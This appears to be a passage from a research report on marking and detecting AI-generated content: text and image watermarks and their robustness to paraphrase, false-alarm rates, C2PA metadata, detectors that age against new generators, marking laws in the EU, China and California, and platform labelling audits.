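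| Method | Unedited | First paraphrase test | Second paraphrase test | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (2023) | 100.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 64.2 |
| SynthID-Text (2024) | 99.2 | 44.1 | 25.1 | 44.1 |
| SAMark (2026) | 94.5 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.2 |

SynthID-Text, the newer of the two established methods, did worse than the green list on every test. Google's main improvement protected the quality of the text but did not make the watermark harder to lose. SAMark did better on the edited texts, especially in the second paraphrase test, but worse on unedited ones. SAMark's inventors ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

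A smaller test gave much worse results for both established methods. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), software detected SynthID in 59 marked texts, about 20 per cent of the total, and paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of them. The software detected the green-list watermark in 30 per cent of marked texts and in none after paraphrasing. The low rates before editing suggest that the test conditions were unusually hard, so the loss after paraphrasing is more informative than the exact detection rates.

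Better detection software can find some watermarks that editing has weakened. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a trained classifier that consistently beat the plain z-score through up to eight rounds of paraphrasing. New watermarks may also appear faster, because Gloaguen and colleagues have used AI agents to invent and rank them in *AutoMark* (2026). But OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

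### False alarms

As with counterfeit banknotes, false alarms can outnumber correct detections if marked text is rare. If only ten of 1,000 passages carry a watermark, software that finds 80 per cent of marked passages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag eight passages correctly and about ten wrongly.

The real false-alarm rate can also be higher than the promised one. Many methods guarantee a rate of 1 per cent only on average over all possible keys, but a company normally checks every text with the same key. If one key in ten wrongly flagged 10 per cent of human texts and the rest flagged none, the average would be 1 per cent, but a company that happened to draw one of the bad keys would wrongly flag ten times as many texts as it had promised.

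Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each method on many kinds of human-written text. They called a key bad if it wrongly flagged more than 1.5 per cent of the texts in a collection. In the worst collection for each method, 14.7 per cent of green-list keys were bad, compared with 5.1 per cent for SynthID-Text's average score and 4.5 per cent for textGrain. The two newer methods did better partly because they use four preceding tokens, so common phrases are less likely to cause false flags under a particular key. This also makes their watermarks easier to lose when people edit the text.

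SynthID's trained detector did much worse. It has no formula for how unmarked text should score, so its users must set the cut-off with sample texts. When Dao and colleagues set it with ordinary web pages, the detector worked as promised on similar pages. On Python code, every key produced too many false alarms, and the average key flagged over a third of the unmarked samples. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a version of this detector but can't confirm it. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a rival watermark, uses a formula instead, partly because a false alarm can amount to a wrongful accusation.

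A much stricter cut-off would solve the problem for methods that have a valid formula. To keep the overall risk below 1 per cent, Dao and colleagues recommend a cut-off for which the formula gives an average false positive rate of 0.0025 per cent, which is 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent. At most 0.5 per cent of keys can then have a false positive rate above 0.5 per cent, because any more would push the average over 0.0025 per cent. The chance of drawing such a key, plus the chance of a false alarm with any other key, is therefore at most 1 per cent.

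For the z-test, this raises the cut-off from about 2.3 to about 4.1. At 1,000 tokens, the change makes almost no difference to detection of textGrain, but when SynthID-Text is detected using its average score, the detection rate falls from 97.8 to 93.4 per cent. Detection falls more for shorter passages.

A correct result from a watermark check can still mislead, because Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A person who drafts an essay and asks Claude to rework it may get the same result as someone who wrote none of their essay.

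### Images, audio and video

Some methods add a watermark to an image while it is being generated. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A method called Tree-Ring hides a pattern in that starting noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to look for the pattern. Another method, Stable Signature, adjusts the last part of the generator so that every picture it makes contains the same hidden string of bits.

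Google's image watermark is instead applied to the finished picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that learn together. An encoder, E, makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a decoder, D, learns to recognise them. Training looks for the pair that minimises:

average of [error(D(τ(E(x))), marked) + error(D(τ(x)), unmarked)], with d(x, E(x)) ≤ ε

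Here x is a picture and τ is a random change such as cropping, compression or a photo filter. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition at the end keeps d, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, below a limit ε. A higher limit would make the watermark easier to detect but also more visible.

Google chose this approach so that one system could mark pictures from all its present and future generators. But the marking alters the finished picture and takes extra computing time, although for audio and video much of it can happen while generation continues. By 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

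Google's developers checked that the watermark was invisible by comparing marked and unmarked versions of pictures side by side. They wanted the two to be so alike that they could do little better than guess which was marked. Outside raters then looked for visual flaws in single pictures. Drawings, logos and pictures with few colours were the hardest to mark invisibly.

Gowal and colleagues also compared the version that Google offers to partners with other watermarks for finished pictures. They set every detector to a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and applied many everyday changes to the pictures. On average, Google's detector missed the fewest marked pictures, and raters noticed its watermark least. This newer image watermark therefore outperformed older ones on the same test, unlike SynthID-Text under paraphrasing. But Google tested its own product, and a detector that does well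 on average could still be weak against one particular change.

Image watermarks can have bad keys too. Dao and colleagues detected almost every unedited picture marked with Tree-Ring, Stable Signature or VideoSeal. But in the worst collection of unmarked pictures for each method, 4 to 12 per cent of keys produced too many false alarms. Setting the cut-offs with ordinary photographs made the false alarms worse for other kinds of picture, such as chest X-rays. Dao and colleagues did not test SynthID-Image.

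### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is a signed record of a file's origin rather than a pattern hidden in the content. Most large AI companies use C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use it too.

The program that makes a file records how it made it. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the content, then signs the record and fingerprint with a private key. Software that checks the file recalculates the fingerprint and verifies the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the content or the record since the signing.

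Anyone can do this check, because the public key can verify signatures but can't create them. Most text watermarks use the same secret key for marking and checking, so a company that published its key would let others produce text with its watermark. Researchers have designed text watermarks with separate public keys, as Nemecek and colleagues note, but the SynthID-Text and textGrain detectors rely on secret keys.

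Metadata can carry much more detail than a watermark, including a file's editing history, but it is easily lost. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploading, downloading, resizing or changing the format of a picture can strip its metadata. A screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata. OpenAI gives no figure for how often such losses happen.

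OpenAI uses both metadata and watermarks. It began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024, then added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but metadata gives more information if it survives. Determined users can still remove or imitate current marks.

### Who can check

Public tools for checking marks are more developed for images than for text. Anyone can upload a picture or video to Gemini and ask whether AI made it, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Gemini looks for SynthID watermarks and C2PA records. OpenAI has a public checker for images and audio, which at launch recognised only OpenAI's content. If it finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, since the file may have lost one.

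No shared service checks text for different companies' marks. Google's *SynthID Detector* portal covers text as well as images, audio and video, but only detects content marked with SynthID, and Google has given access mainly to early testers and journalists. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of errors. Anthropic promised a detection service in August 2026. Each company has its own key, so checking an essay against all three would require access to three separate detectors.

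Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a model marks its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) had no access to Anthropic's detector and tried a published test that works without the key. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in a Claude model that Anthropic describes as marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but Desyatirikov treated the result as inconclusive because the model refused some versions of the request more often than others, which could have distorted the pattern. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matching samples with and without the watermark, disclose their settings and let independent auditors inspect how they manage their keys.

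## How detectors that need no mark fare against new generators

An AI watermark or signed record helps only if whoever made the content attached one. Detectors that need no mark look for traces that generators leave unintentionally. These traces differ between generators, so a detector that works well one year may fail on generators released the next.

### What a detector learns

Developers start with a large set of items that they know to be real or AI-generated. For each item the detector calculates a probability, p, that it is AI-generated, and training adjusts the detector to reduce its average error. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, use the standard formula for that error:

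error = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a generated picture and 0 for a real one. If the detector gives a generated picture a 0.9 probability of being generated, the error is 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the error is 2.3, so confident mistakes count heavily. After training, the detector flags every picture whose probability exceeds a cut-off of 0.5.

Ding and colleagues' detector filters each picture to bring out fine texture and the relations between neighbouring pixels and between colours. It also measures the strength of repeating patterns of different sizes and directions. When the researchers removed any one filter and retrained the detector, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The detector therefore combined many weak traces, none of which was an obvious flaw.

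In text, word choice is one of the traces. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then measured how much the vocabularies of any two versions differed:

difference = ½ Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

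P and Q are the frequencies of a word in the two versions' rewrites, M is the average of P and Q, and Σ sums over all words. The difference is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two versions share no words. The larger the difference was, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). Vocabulary may not be the cause, since versions that use different words probably differ in other ways too.

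Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, propose that every generator leaves a unique imprint that doesn't help a detector recognise fakes from other generators. They trained small detectors on fakes from 2018 to 2024 in date order. The best training methods preserved much of what the detectors had learned about old generators, but the detectors performed close to chance on future ones. Taken strictly, their claim is wrong for text, where detectors often recognise the output of models missing from their training data.

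### Old detectors and new fakes

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They tested nine freely available detectors on this material and compared the results with those from earlier benchmarks. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

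The table shows the three detectors' average results for each medium. The researchers retrained the detectors on 60 per cent of the new material and tested the retrained versions on the rest.

| Medium | Earlier benchmarks | 2024 fakes | 2024 fakes, after retraining | Best commercial detector, 2024 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
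| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls in detector performance of 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Their results for individual detectors match the audio and image figures but give only 41 per cent for video. Age explains only part of the falls. The collection was also unusually hard, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. The commercial audio score is probably too high, since the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

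In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) measured ageing more directly by running unchanged detectors on three years of images from the social network X. They used 10,866 real images and as many that appeared to be AI-generated, judging mainly by notes X users had written about them. The detector RINE caught 74.7 per cent of the AI images from early 2023 but 39.3 per cent of those from late 2025. B-Free's rate fell from 70.7 to 41.7 per cent. False alarms stayed fairly stable, so the detectors had not simply begun flagging fewer images of both kinds.

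Tests on the newest generators give even lower scores. Ding and colleagues tried 15 published detectors on pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, mixed with an equal number of real photographs. The best detector classified 55.4 per cent correctly. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make video clips of people speaking in public. The detector that did best on older face-manipulation videos had an AUC of 0.943 on those videos but 0.498 on the new clips. However, all nine detectors tested were trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019, so the result shows how detectors perform when they aren't updated, rather than what an up-to-date detector can do.

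Training on more recent data can improve detectors a great deal. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a detector that averaged an AUC of 0.934 on 14 recent generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Sora 2. RINE and B-Free, whose catch rates had nearly halved on X, reached 0.837 and 0.888 after training on the same data. The test images differed from those on X, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test. *VendorBench-100* (2026) found that commercial detection services typically beat free detectors and general-purpose AI models on the same images, although the sample was small.

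### Sudden failures on text

Nakajima and Mizuno set their detectors to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human abstracts. A detector trained on text from the model version it was judging typically caught 99.9 per cent of the AI rewrites. But new versions arrive before anyone has collected training text from them, so the researchers also trained detectors only on earlier versions from the same company. For 18 of 20 new versions, these detectors caught at least 85 per cent of the rewrites, but they caught only 26.6 per cent from GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download and run.

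A detector can keep working through several generator releases and then fail badly on the next, so its age is a poor guide to its reliability. It can also fail on older models. Detectors trained on any of OpenAI's three latest versions caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

Commercial text detectors are similarly uneven. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened one category of submissions with the detector Pangram and rejected 178 of them, 18.4 per cent, without review. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's.

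Other tests were more favourable. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its rival GPTZero both flagged all 200 texts from recent models and none of the 200 human ones. In *IdeaLens* (2026), a later version, Pangram 4, flagged at least 99 per cent of the stories by each of four new models. Another detector in that test caught 83 per cent of the stories by GPT-6 Astra but only 17 per cent of those by Claude Fable 5.1.

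Pangram 4 did much worse on mathematics. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, found that it flagged only 36 per cent of proofs by leading models, even when given the original formatting code. After they reset its cut-off to allow false alarms on 0.1 per cent of human passages, it caught 87.5 per cent. Most of the missed proofs evidently contained usable traces, but the standard cut-off was too strict for this kind of writing. A strict cut-off does not explain the failures of the image detectors in Ding and colleagues' study, because their scores barely separated real pictures from generated ones.

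### What retraining restores

Ding and colleagues retrained existing image detectors on 12,660 pictures, including about 240 from each of the 26 generators. The best two classified 87.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and the researchers' own detector reached 88.5 per cent. But on two other collections from 2026, the retrained detectors scored only about 50 to 70 per cent. Retraining had mostly taught them to recognise those 26 generators. One of the other collections also includes real photographs with AI edits, which may explain some of the difference.

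The choice of training material can matter as much as its age. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best video detector on about 70 fake clips from a single generator and tested it on all seven generators. Training on HunyuanVideo clips raised the average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82 and the AUC for Google's Veo 3.1 from 0.77 to 0.96, although the detector had not been trained on any Veo clips. Training on clips from LTX, another generator, lowered the average to 0.72.

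Detectors may not need much data to keep up with each new generator. In *EvoKnow* (2026), ten pictures from each generator new to the detector were enough for an average accuracy of 97 to 99 per cent, but the generators tested were old. *Fleet* (2026) describes five updates in a row, each using a few samples. Accuracy on GPT-4o's pictures was 88 per cent after the detector's update for that model and 91 per cent after later updates, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original material.

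Even a large amount of training data does not guarantee that detectors fully recover their performance. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) provided 1.1 million training images and tested detectors on images that had been further processed. On the hardest set, the best existing detector had an AUC of 0.550 and the best retrained one had 0.752.

Detectors must also keep catching the output of old generators, because people still use those generators and their past output stays online. The standard method is to retrain on everything collected so far, which *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) says is effective but requires a lot of computation. Fontana and colleagues' incremental updates were 155 times faster, though usually less accurate.

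Another option is to run a separate detector for every model version, but then the false alarms add up. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors that each flagged 1 per cent of human abstracts. Together they flagged 11.9 per cent. Their mistakes partly overlapped; if they had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or 21 per cent. The group missed only 1.4 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some. Adjusting the group's 23 cut-offs together reduced its false alarms to about the same level, but it then missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

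An update to a detector may not stay effective for long. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Pangram classified 66 per cent of GPT-5.4's abstracts as human-written shortly after the model came out in March 2026. Pangram 3.3.2, released in May, did much better, but it missed four in five rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, which came out in August.

Banknote security features have lasted longer than these detectors. Counterfeits of the redesigned Canadian and British notes multiplied only after four to eight years. RINE's catch rate on X nearly halved in about two and a half years, and within three months of its May update, Pangram was missing most of the text from one model. But detectors are also quicker to repair. Pangram took about two months to improve its detection of GPT-5.4, whereas Australia took nine years from starting work on its second polymer series to issuing the first note.

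### How well people do

Shykula and colleagues also showed their clips to volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6 per cent of the new fakes, compared with 74.5 per cent of older ones, and correctly accepted about 76 per cent of the real videos in both cases. These pooled results give about 0.8 for the new fakes and 1.35 for the older ones on the d′ scale from the Dutch banknote experiments. Members of the public scored 1.8 after seeing and touching a banknote for about a second.

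The volunteers labelled 25 per cent of one generator's videos as fake, about the same share as for real videos, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Three automatic detectors still had AUCs of about 0.8 on those clips, so software can evidently use traces that people don't see.

Other studies of video found similar difficulties. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) correctly classified 43 per cent of clips generated from a text description. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers recognised 60 per cent of generated crisis videos but also labelled 23 per cent of real ones as generated.

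People may also be growing more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that accuracy on fake speech barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, while accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. AI clones of a particular person's voice can be harder to spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook them for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Results vary with the task, but 17 of 30 studies reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reported no confidence that people beat chance.

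### When fakes are rare

As with watermark checks, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when fakes are rare. The share of a detector's alarms that are right is:

share right = r × c ÷ [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

Here r is the share of items that are fake, c is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Suppose 1 per cent of a million images are forgeries, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine images. It raises 9,500 true alarms and 19,800 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are right.

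The table compares this example with three others, again assuming a million items of which 1 per cent are fake. The last two use measured rates, from Chrysidis and colleagues' images and from Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
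| Same detector after ageing | 40% | 2% | 4,000 | 19,800 | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini on images from X | 55% | 15% | 5,500 | 149,000 | 4% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 on Muse-Glimmer text | 20% | 0.02% | 2,020 | 198 | 91% |

As a detector ages, it catches fewer forgeries, so a larger share of its alarms are false even if it raises no more false alarms than before. The 2 per cent false positive rate in the example is also optimistic. The lowest rate among the six systems that Chrysidis and colleagues tested was 15 per cent, for GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model.

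Pangram misses four fifths of the fakes, but most of its alarms are right because its false positive rate is very low. That may suit a journal that wants to avoid accusing honest authors, though most undisclosed AI text would remain. The false positive rate is uncertain because it rests on a single mistake in 5,000 abstracts. At 0.11 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, only 65 per cent of the alarms would be right.

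## What has happened to AI forgery since marking began

Most marking is too recent for a long before-and-after comparison of AI forgery. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before Europe, China or California required marks. Only 19 (38 per cent) had adequate watermarking. Four of the 50 adequately labelled deepfakes, which are realistic AI pictures or recordings of real people or events.

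### Which companies mark their output

Many of the largest Western AI companies have since promised to mark what their generators produce. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice with one section for companies that provide generators and another for organisations that publish AI content. On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the first section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI, Adobe, Runway and ElevenLabs were not among them. The second section had 219 signatories.

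Whether a company has signed is a poor guide to whether it marks its files. For an upload test in September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) collected AI images and videos and checked them for marks. A picture from xAI's Grok contained C2PA metadata, and one from Runway contained both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark, although neither company had signed. Meta had signed, but the only mark found in its picture was a simple metadata tag. The tools used could not have recognised a hidden watermark of Meta's own.

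The European rules seem to have sped up the marking of text. Anthropic's watermark arrived with them. In September, Nemecek and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had built a text watermark and withheld it. But a month later, OpenAI announced textGrain in a document about the rules.

Public tools for reading the marks are often missing or unreliable. In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public checker, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six companies had a checker that recognised every image from its own generator. They tested the tools within weeks of a legal deadline, so some companies may have added or improved them since.

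Marking is harder to ensure with open-weight models. A company can publish marking code with a model, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave that code out. Mistral's promise is therefore a better guide to its own services than to what other people do with the models it releases. The audits described here tested companies' own tools, so they don't estimate how much unmarked material open-weight models produce.

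### Three marking laws

| Law | Applies from | Main duty on AI companies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels | Whatever existing laws provide |
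| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, amended on 30 September | Hidden marks in images, audio and video, and a free checking tool | $5,000 per violation per day |

The later European date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act just before the marking duty began. It gives providers four extra months for systems that were on the market before 2 August, so the duty has applied to those systems for only days.

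Under European law, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output, and organisations that use them must visibly label deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A social platform that only hosts someone else's post has neither duty.

According to Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), the maximum fine for a large company is the higher of two limits, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The Commission's AI Office enforces the marking rules when the same company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities cover most other systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says enforcement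 will depend on member states giving those authorities enough resources.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that the European law does not require companies to test their marks under a shared procedure, submit to an independent audit or let outsiders run the checker. Regulators could end up with high formal compliance and little idea of how well the marks work.

China acted earlier and covers more of the chain. Four agencies issued the rules in March 2025, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Chinese text, which Zhejiang A&F University has republished, gives duties to several groups:

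- Platforms must add their own name or code to the metadata of AI content that they distribute.
- App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling documents.
- Users must declare AI content when they post it.
- Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

A forger might also exploit an exception that lets users request content without a visible label if the user agreement makes them responsible for labelling it. The provider must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. The record may give investigators a lead, but it doesn't warn the people who see the content.

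When China's AI labeling rules took effect, companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the video platform Douyin introduced compliance measures, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Zhipu's chatbot now shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy.

California's act does not require marks in text. The hidden mark it does require must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Previously, the act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and companies had to offer an optional visible label. SB 1000, the amendment of 30 September, removed both provisions (text in CalMatters, 2026).

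Only public authorities can sue under the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). A company that committed one violation a day for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest AI companies. The act also applies to some people who adapt a licensed model. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. But the provider doesn't have to look for such changes, and an anonymous user may never be identified.

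The part of the Californian law most likely to change what the public sees has not yet taken effect. From January 2027 large platforms must let users inspect provenance information, and from 2028 new cameras and recorders must add it to what they capture, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Further duties for websites that host downloadable models will begin in 2027 or 2028.

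### Whether platforms show the marks

In late 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had C2PA metadata and posted it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave any indication that the video was AI-generated. No platform kept the metadata or let users see it, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. One video is too few to estimate how often labelling fails, but the loss of the metadata on all eight platforms is unlikely to be a coincidence.

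In a larger audit in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos.

A second audit, in March 2026, found some improvement. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a test using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the test posts on their platforms, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14 per cent) and was the only platform that had not improved.

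The failures depended heavily on which company's tool had made the file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the content from OpenAI's models, but that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to content from its website. If Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally, a platform that labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta would score 67 per cent. So LinkedIn and Pinterest may have failed to label files more often because the marks were missing than because the platforms did not read them.

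A platform may read a mark and still show no label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it. A platform could, for example, use the data to investigate an account. That might help against forgers, but it doesn't warn people who see the post.

The audits probably overstate how often platforms label deliberate forgeries, because they tested ordinary AI content, whereas a forger can strip the metadata or choose a generator that adds none. However, both audits took place before the European and Californian duties began. Repeating them after January 2027 would show whether the law has led to more labelling than voluntary promises did.

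Partial labelling also makes the absence of a label uninformative. If a is the share of pictures that are AI-generated and l is the share of those that a platform labels, then, assuming it never labels a real picture by mistake:

AI share of unlabelled pictures = a × (1 − l) ÷ [a × (1 − l) + (1 − a)]

Suppose 10 per cent of the pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of them. Then 6.9 per cent of its unlabelled pictures are AI-generated. At LinkedIn's labelling rate of 67 per cent the figure is 3.5 per cent, and at Instagram's 14 per cent it is 8.7 per cent. The absence of a label therefore doesn't prove that a picture is real on any of these platforms.

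### Whether people react to labels

Even consistent labelling may not change much. The Dais' *Human or AI* describes an experiment in which Canadian residents saw AI-generated content with different kinds of labels on an imitation of Facebook. Small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted the content or would share it. Only a full-screen label, which hid the content until the user removed it, significantly reduced exposure.

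Dennett wanted devices to interrupt an artificial message with a warning, much like the full-screen label. The Dais found no social media platform that used such a label. Its experiment gives some support to Dennett's idea but little to the small labels that platforms use.

If platforms put a full-screen label on everything made with AI, users would have to click through warnings on advertisements, jokes and holiday pictures, and many would presumably learn to dismiss them. The label also indicates only how someone made a picture, and the same generator can produce both honest and fraudulent ones. Platforms could reserve the strongest warning for realistic pictures of real people, but software would then have to assess the content as well as detect the mark.

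People in the experiment knew they were taking part in a survey, so they may have behaved differently than they would when scrolling through their own feeds. Choosing whether to share a post is also very different from deciding whether to send money to a caller, so labels could affect fraud more or less than they affected sharing. A finance worker approving a payment, for example, has a much better reason to act on a warning than someone looking at a picture of a celebrity.

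### Why AI forgery has no equivalent of ppm

A central bank can calculate ppm because a laboratory confirms each fake and the bank knows how many genuine notes it has issued. There is no such count of fakes or of genuine items for AI forgery. Nobody knows how many genuine photographs, calls or messages people receive in a year, and one forged video can reach anywhere from no one to a million people. Several organisations each count a different part of the problem.

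The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center records complaints and reported losses from people who believe they are victims of online crime, so it misses victims who don't come forward. Those who do may not know that a voice was cloned, or may blame AI for a scam that didn't use it. Broader fraud totals don't isolate the effect of AI either. Senator Becker's office says scams involving impersonation, cloned voices, fake images and phishing cost Americans more than $1 billion a year, but doesn't say how much of that would have been impossible without AI.

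Statistics on sexual imagery of children are more systematic. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, counts the reports it receives, mostly from technology companies. Reports involving generative AI rose about 14-fold, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counts reports its own analysts have confirmed. Confirmed reports involving AI rose nearly fivefold over the same period, from 51 to 245.

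Both series rise steeply, and they cover years when some large companies were already marking images. But the size of the rise depends on who is counting, as with the Federal Reserve's and the Secret Service's figures for fake dollars. A technology company that starts scanning more files will send in more reports even if the number of images stays the same. Marks also do little to prevent the harm these series measure, because a sexual image of a real child or adult can injure that person even if every viewer knows it is AI-generated.

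Researchers studying political deepfakes and impersonation often rely on collections of news reports such as the AI Incident Database. These collections are useful for learning how forgers operate, but a change in their totals from one year to the next is weak evidence about how much forgery there is. One incident may involve a single victim or a campaign that reaches thousands. The totals also rise when journalists become more interested in AI, and they leave out frauds that victims keep quiet about.

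### What it would take to isolate the effect of marking

None of these audits, experiments or counts measures whether marking has reduced forgery. Comparing totals from before and after August 2026 would not measure it either, because marking changes how many forgeries people recognise. Suppose forgers produce 1,000 deceptive videos a year and investigators identify 20 per cent of them as AI-generated. Marking then cuts the number to 600 but raises the share identified to 50 per cent. The recorded total would rise from 200 to 300 even though forgery fell by 40 per cent. In Quercioli and Smith's model, easier checking can likewise raise or lower the published count of fake banknotes.

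The staggered deadlines offer a better comparison. A researcher could follow forgeries from generators that began marking in August and from others that waited until December:

estimated effect = (later − earlier, for generators that began marking) − (later − earlier, for generators that had not)

The subtraction would remove changes that affected both groups equally, such as those caused by an election or a new kind of scam. It would not correct for forgers who switch to unmarked generators. If forgeries from the newly marked generators fell from 1,000 to 700 while those from the unmarked group rose from 500 to 800, the estimate would be 600 forgeries prevented, even though the total stayed at 1,500. A large part of the apparent benefit could be displacement, which is also a problem with the Reserve Bank of Australia's estimate for its new $50 note.

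Researchers would also need to know which generator produced each forgery, including the unmarked ones, which a comparison based on the marks would miss. The two European deadlines were only four months apart, which was too short for most forgers to adapt or for many court cases to finish.

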